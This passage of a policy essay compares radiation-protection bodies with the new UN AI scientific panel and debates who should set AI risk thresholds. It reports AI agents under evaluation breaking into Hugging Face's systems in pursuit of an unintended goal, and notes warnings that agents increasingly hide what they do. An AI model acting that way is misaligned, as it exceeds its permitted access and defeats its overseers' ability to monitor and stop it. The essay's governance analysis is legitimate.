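The French had an even earlier say on radon, the radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground. Jean-François Lecomte of IRSN, who was running the ICRP's task group on radon, set up a "mirror group" of about twenty interested people in France to discuss the subject in parallel. They could raise points with him months before the draft went online. At the 2010 meeting, participants noted that most of the harm comes from the many buildings with moderate levels of 200 to 300 becquerels per cubic metre, while the draft was moving toward a reference level of 300. WHO had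 preferred 100 for this reason, but France and several other countries with a lot of radon would have had trouble meeting it.

French specialists could probably influence the ICRP more through this group than a stranger could by filling in a web form. But the man collecting their objections was also responsible for the draft, and an ICRP commissioner chaired the larger group. Countries without their own specialists could hardly run either kind of review.

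### What research on public opinion adds

A good procedure may deserve public trust but not gain it. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg studied public confidence in the United Nations using the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people in many countries the same questions. They found that the UN's performance and people's confidence in their own political institutions both helped explain how much confidence people had in the UN. They found little support for the idea that better representation in the UN's decisions made people trust it more.

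In an experiment published in 2019, Dellmuth, Tallberg and Jan Aart Scholte found a larger role for procedure. They surveyed people in four countries in different parts of the world about international organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate, and varied the descriptions of the organisations to see which qualities changed people's opinions. Democratic, expert and fair procedures all mattered, and so did the corresponding qualities of the results. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies.

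The experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled what people heard. The survey is closer to ordinary life, in which few people know how the UN reaches a decision. If that explains why their results differ, openness raises acceptance mainly among people who learn about it. But hardly anyone outside the profession follows the ICRP's consultations. The experiment also included no organisation that sets radiation limits. Citizens can see whether prices are rising, but they can't see the cancers that a dose limit has prevented, so they may have to rely more on procedure when judging the ICRP than when judging an economic body.

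Confidence in national institutions could matter even more, since most people encounter the ICRP's numbers through their own government. A parent in Fukushima who thought that officials had hidden the danger would have had little reason to trust a figure just because those officials called it international. Better consultation by the ICRP would have done little for her, but her government might have helped by admitting the uncertainty and asking parents what level they could accept.

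The experimental result also supports critics who see consultation as cover. If people think better of an organisation after hearing that it consults, it can gain trust from a consultation that changes nothing. The British agency's report guards against this by listing, for every question, what people said and what the agency changed, so readers can see how often it made "only minor editorial changes". The ICRP could do the same when it consults on its next general recommendations, and could report separately the comments from regulators, companies, patients and people who live with the exposure.

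## Whether an AI scientific panel should set risk thresholds

Governments must now decide how far to repeat these arrangements for artificial intelligence. Since February 2026 the United Nations has had a panel of 40 experts who assess the risks of AI, but nobody has asked them to say how much risk is too much. Some governments and scientists want an international body to define thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability at which a developer would have to stop or add safeguards. If the panel set them, it would do two jobs that radiation protection splits between UNSCEAR, which assesses the harm, and the ICRP, which recommends the limits.

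### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. Under its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year summarising existing research, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The Panel may therefore tell governments what the evidence shows but not what to do about it. A threshold is an instruction to governments and companies, so the Panel has no authority to issue one.

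The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military uses of AI. That limit would be awkward for a threshold, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can probably break into military ones too.

The Secretary-General ran an open call and picked the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. He had to consider expertise, region and gender, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. The General Assembly voted on his list as a whole on 12 February 2026 and approved it 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

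*General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the United Nations' summary of the February meeting, reports that the US delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the Panel's founding resolution pass without a vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who its delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because it could not reject that expert without voting against the other 39.

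Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining behind the resolution in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the Panel's 40 members hold their main posts at large American technology firms.

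Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an assembly of member states decides how authors prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. The resolution on the AI panel leaves all of this open. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

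### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The report describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. Radiation protection faced a milder version of this dilemma. The ICRP could wait for the bomb survivors' cancers to appear and then tighten its limits, and although the delay harmed some workers, the mistake could still be corrected.

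Some of the Panel's findings are relevant to whether anyone could apply a threshold. The Panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. It also found that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. The Indian Express quotes the Panel's judgement that the institutions needed to assess capability and risk independently "remain embryonic".

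In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), attributes the breach to three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as a sign of safety.

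The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. "Reliably" leaves the acceptable level of risk unspecified, much as "significant" does in WHO's definition of safe drinking-water. An operator who can shut down an agent 99 times in 100 has reliable control if the agent sorts photographs, but perhaps not if it runs a power grid. Engineers can measure how often the shutdown works, but how often it must work is a tolerability judgement that the Panel has not made.

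Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries. This probably explains how the Panel could comment on a July incident by September. The speed also meant less checking, since the Panel released the brief as an advance unedited version and, as Oweke points out, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Such a brief would be a reasonable basis for warning governments, but not for setting a limit that they might copy into law.

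A further brief, on helping countries build their own capacity, came out on 22 November 2026. It encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages, in which the systems may perform worse or be less safe. Such tests would give more local evidence than the ICRP uses, because a millisievert does the same damage in any country, while a chatbot's safeguards may work in English and fail in a Caribbean creole.

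Even an assessment without recommendations involves choices that people can dispute. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the preliminary report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. He traces the wording to earlier OECD and European Union definitions, and thinks the Panel went further than they did in an attempt to be neutral. His criticism is fair for thresholds in particular, because a regulator who thinks of AI as a company's product rather than a free-standing system may ask whether the company took enough care, as well as whether the model is too dangerous.

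### Thresholds that already exist

Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report summarises research without recommending policy. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Agreement between the report and the panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, just as agreement between UNSCEAR and the ICRP was less impressive because Sievert chaired both.

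The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties to test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which answers to elected politicians, can change the threshold. It also selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise it and can alert it to dangerous models but do not set the threshold.

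The European threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not the harm the model might do. Radiation limits don't measure harm directly either, but the ICRP can convert a dose into an estimated number of cancers. Nobody has a comparable conversion for training operations, so no one can say how much safer a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would be. The main merit of the European threshold is that it is easy to check, but it will be a poor guide to danger if developers learn to build more capable models with less computing.

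AI companies also write thresholds for themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI chooses the wording, designs the tests and judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ICRP, by contrast, does not run power stations. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to safety measures but has no formal enforcement.

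### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare such capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a given disaster by more than a certain amount. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably. They therefore advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds in practice. They also think regulators should work on risk thresholds, because regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define them.

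A risk threshold is difficult to apply. Suppose a government sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that an AI agent, given a certain kind of task, breaks into a system it should leave alone. If the agent never does this in testing, testers can be 95% confident that the true chance is below about 3 divided by the number of runs. They would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a break-in to be that confident that the agent meets the limit. Even then, the result holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the Panel warns in its September brief that agents are getting better at hiding what they do.

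A capability threshold needs far fewer tests than a risk threshold, since a handful of successful break-ins shows that a model is capable of them. But it still depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, which is harder to see. Whoever decides that a model may help an expert but not a novice make a pathogen has already judged how many novices would try and how many deaths would be too many.

The total risk also depends on the number of models. The Panel counted 107 notable AI models released in 2025. If a regulator allowed each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and all of them were at that limit, the total chance would be about 1% a year, or roughly one in ten over a decade. Few models would come near the limit, so this overstates the danger. Still, none of the AI thresholds described here limits the combined risk from all models, whereas radiation protection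 has a limit for all regulated sources together as well as constraints on single ones.

### Who should set them

Serwer would extend the ICRP's model to AI. But he says sound radiation limits had to wait until scientists could measure doses. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system, so a committee formed today would be in much the same position as the radiologists of 1928.

Serwer also credits the IPCC with helping to establish 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming as norms that governments accept, "however grudgingly and ineffectively". This example fits a division of labour between scientists and governments better than it fits the ICRP's model. The scientists described the probable effects of different levels of warming, and governments wrote the two figures into the 2015 Paris Agreement.

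Many political leaders want states to set AI thresholds. On 21 September 2026, the day the Panel released its brief on loss of control, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

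The statement does not specify any thresholds or who would write them. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. According to the Panel's preliminary report, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China, so at most 10% is in the countries that signed.

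About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower proposal in October, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Advanced models would at first have no connection to outside networks. A containment standard avoids part of the difficulty with thresholds, because an inspector can check for a network connection without estimating the probability of a disaster. The registry would start to supply the records needed to estimate risk.

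Bengio signed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Bengio now co-chairs a panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy, while asking governments in his own name for a particular policy. He is entitled to campaign, and his views were well known before the Assembly appointed him. Still, people who dislike the Panel's findings on loss of control can point to this, much as the ICRP's critics point to regulators who help write the advice they later receive.

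At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced AI models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. This argument from input legitimacy has some force, since 111 of the countries that took part in the Global Dialogue in July had never before joined any discussion on AI.

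Other officials see no need for a global rule-maker. The American government will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, said in October that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with AI systems that escape control. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told an interviewer before the Barbados summit that the aim was to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". In the same interview, he warned that risks do not come only from the most advanced models (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). A clinic that misuses an ordinary model, for example, can harm its patients even if the model is far below any capability threshold.

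Governments have also negotiated a number that did not last. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece by a former OECD official, recalls the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax rate, which unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States from it. The piece nevertheless urges governments to move quickly on AI, as they did when they founded the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Negotiated numbers have more democratic backing than the ICRP's limits, but a government can make a public show of leaving an agreement it has signed, and American politicians had no such agreement to leave in the ICRP's case.

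### Estimating the risk and choosing the threshold

Few AI experts are independent of industry, so a panel could not simply exclude everyone with ties to it. No accident statistics exist for AI catastrophe, so any estimate of the risk has to come from tests, near misses and argument.

The radiation record mainly shows the problem with giving one body a mandate both to estimate harm and to set limits. When the ICRP publishes the two together, governments can present both as science, as Japan's did after the Fukushima accident. If an AI panel announced a threshold, ministers could present that as science too. The panel would also be deciding how much risk people in Barbados or Kenya should bear from models whose profits go mostly to companies in the United States and China. By contrast, the people who gain from a reactor and those who live beside it usually belong to the same country, which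 can hold an election about it.

This is a reason to leave the Panel's mandate roughly as it is. The Panel could estimate how dangerous models would be at several levels of capability, explain its reasoning and uncertainty, and let governments choose which level to use as the threshold. WHO is moving in this direction with its new PFAS review. A government that chose a looser threshold would have to say openly that it was accepting more risk for more benefit.

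The method works less well where the estimates are poor. The members of Britain's committee on internal radiation, CERRIE, agreed that some dose estimates might be wrong by a factor of well over ten, even with decades of studies to work with. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. If the Panel told ministers that a model's yearly risk lay between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the ministers would learn little about where to draw the line, and whoever picked a point in that range would in effect be choosing the threshold. The linear no-threshold model raises the same difficulty for radiation, but the range of plausible answers is much narrower.

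The people doing the two tasks can still meet even if the tasks are kept apart. By Meyer's reasoning, rule-makers should control advisers on AI and the climate more closely than advisers on radiation. A country with a leading AI company may learn that the company's models are dangerous and still let it go ahead, because the country would keep most of the profits and share the danger with everyone else. Better information alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, and governments would have to negotiate the threshold with each other.

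### Members, money and dissent

The Panel already avoids the ICRP's most obvious weakness because its members do not choose their successors. The Assembly appoints them from all regions, whereas the ICRP's Main Commission and committees have nobody from Africa. But governments must accept or reject the list of candidates as a whole, so they have little control over any one member, as Ukraine found. The resolution also has no procedure for removing a member. An appointments committee of scientists from outside the field could consider objections to individual candidates before the Secretary-General submits his list. This would take few resources and would have given Ukraine's complaint a proper hearing.

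Conflicts of interest are also broader for AI than for radiation. Critics of the ICRP and of WHO's expert groups worry mainly about company influence. Governments treat AI as an area of economic and military competition, so an expert who works for a ministry or a state bank may be under as much pressure as one at Google. A rule that covered only company money would not address pressure from governments.

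The resolution has stricter disclosure rules for donors than for members. It requires candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal interests and to keep the declarations up to date, but it does not require anyone to publish them. Voluntary contributions must be public. WHO's withdrawn draft on PFAS shows the risk of publishing a text when outsiders cannot check who wrote it, and IARC shows that publishing each expert's interests by name is workable. This lesson applies fully to the Panel, which needs such a list more than most committees do because four of its members work for large technology firms.

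The resolution invites companies, as well as governments and foundations, to contribute money to the Panel. The ICRP's accounts suggest that publishing donors' names is useful but does not end suspicion. WHO's 2016 rule is a better model because it generally bars a company from funding a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. Under that rule, no developer of advanced AI could pay for work on a threshold that would bind it. The UN could probably afford to refuse company money, since the ICRP manages on little more than a million Canadian dollars a year.

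Access to evidence matters more than money. The companies own the models, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from tests that the companies chose to publish. The regulators who reviewed glyphosate had a similar problem, but other laboratories could buy the weedkiller and test it on mice. Nobody can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The 22 leaders asked for qualified evaluators to have sufficient access, and without it a threshold would depend on claims by the firms it was meant to restrain.

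A provision for dissent is the easiest practice for the Panel to borrow. CERRIE's dissenters published their own report, and the same could easily happen in AI, where well-qualified people disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility. The Panel could let any member attach a signed dissent to a report or brief, and could ask dissenters what result would change their minds. Governments would then learn of disagreements within the Panel before outsiders founded a rival panel.

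### Revision and the route into law

The ICRP took 13 years to revise its general recommendations of 1977 and another 17 to revise those of 1990. WHO expects to take about ten years to set its values for PFAS. Such intervals are tolerable for hazards that do not change, such as the toxicity of arsenic. If AI continues to improve at the rate the Panel reports, the complexity of the tasks it can do will grow by a factor of three to eight in a year, and by a factor of 35 to about 500 over a member's three-year term.

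The yearly report's schedule would therefore suit a threshold better than any schedule in the radiation record. Even a year may be too long, so a threshold would also need triggers for an early review, such as an incident like the one at Hugging Face or a model unexpectedly passing a test. The ICRP's history also shows that a long-standing number can influence the methods people use to check it. In 1974, for example, a new method of comparing risks produced exactly the existing limit for workers. If an AI threshold expired after a year or two unless governments renewed it, they would have to defend the number each time.

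The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue in New York, where the co-chairs must seek agreement among governments on priorities. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its session beginning that September. Supporters of a stronger panel could use that review to add thresholds to its mandate, and opponents could use it to end the Panel. Panel members might therefore hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding in the months before the review. The ICRP's board, which chooses its own successors, does not face this pressure.

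The last difference is how a risk threshold would become law. The Panel could assess the science, as UNSCEAR does for radiation, but outside the European Union there is little in place to turn an AI threshold into national rules, as later steps do for radiation limits. The IAEA gained influence over small countries by attaching safety conditions to the help it gave them. An AI institution would have to influence a few large countries that don't need such help.

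The American refusal of the ICRP's 1990 radiation limits is a poor guide for AI, because it did not expose anyone in Europe to more radiation. An AI model trained in California can reach computers everywhere, so a country that kept to an international threshold would still be exposed to models from a country that ignored it.

Countries that buy AI have some influence as customers. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that companies should have to accept common security principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants sales to be conditional on the buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency. The hormone dispute at the WTO shows a risk in Macron's proposal. If trade agreements came to treat an international AI threshold as they treat Codex food standards, a country that wanted a stricter threshold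 would have to support it with a risk assessment, and few countries could produce one for AI. Mottley's condition needs no agreed number, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could decide not to sell there rather than accept it. She would have a better chance if many small countries demanded the same clause together.
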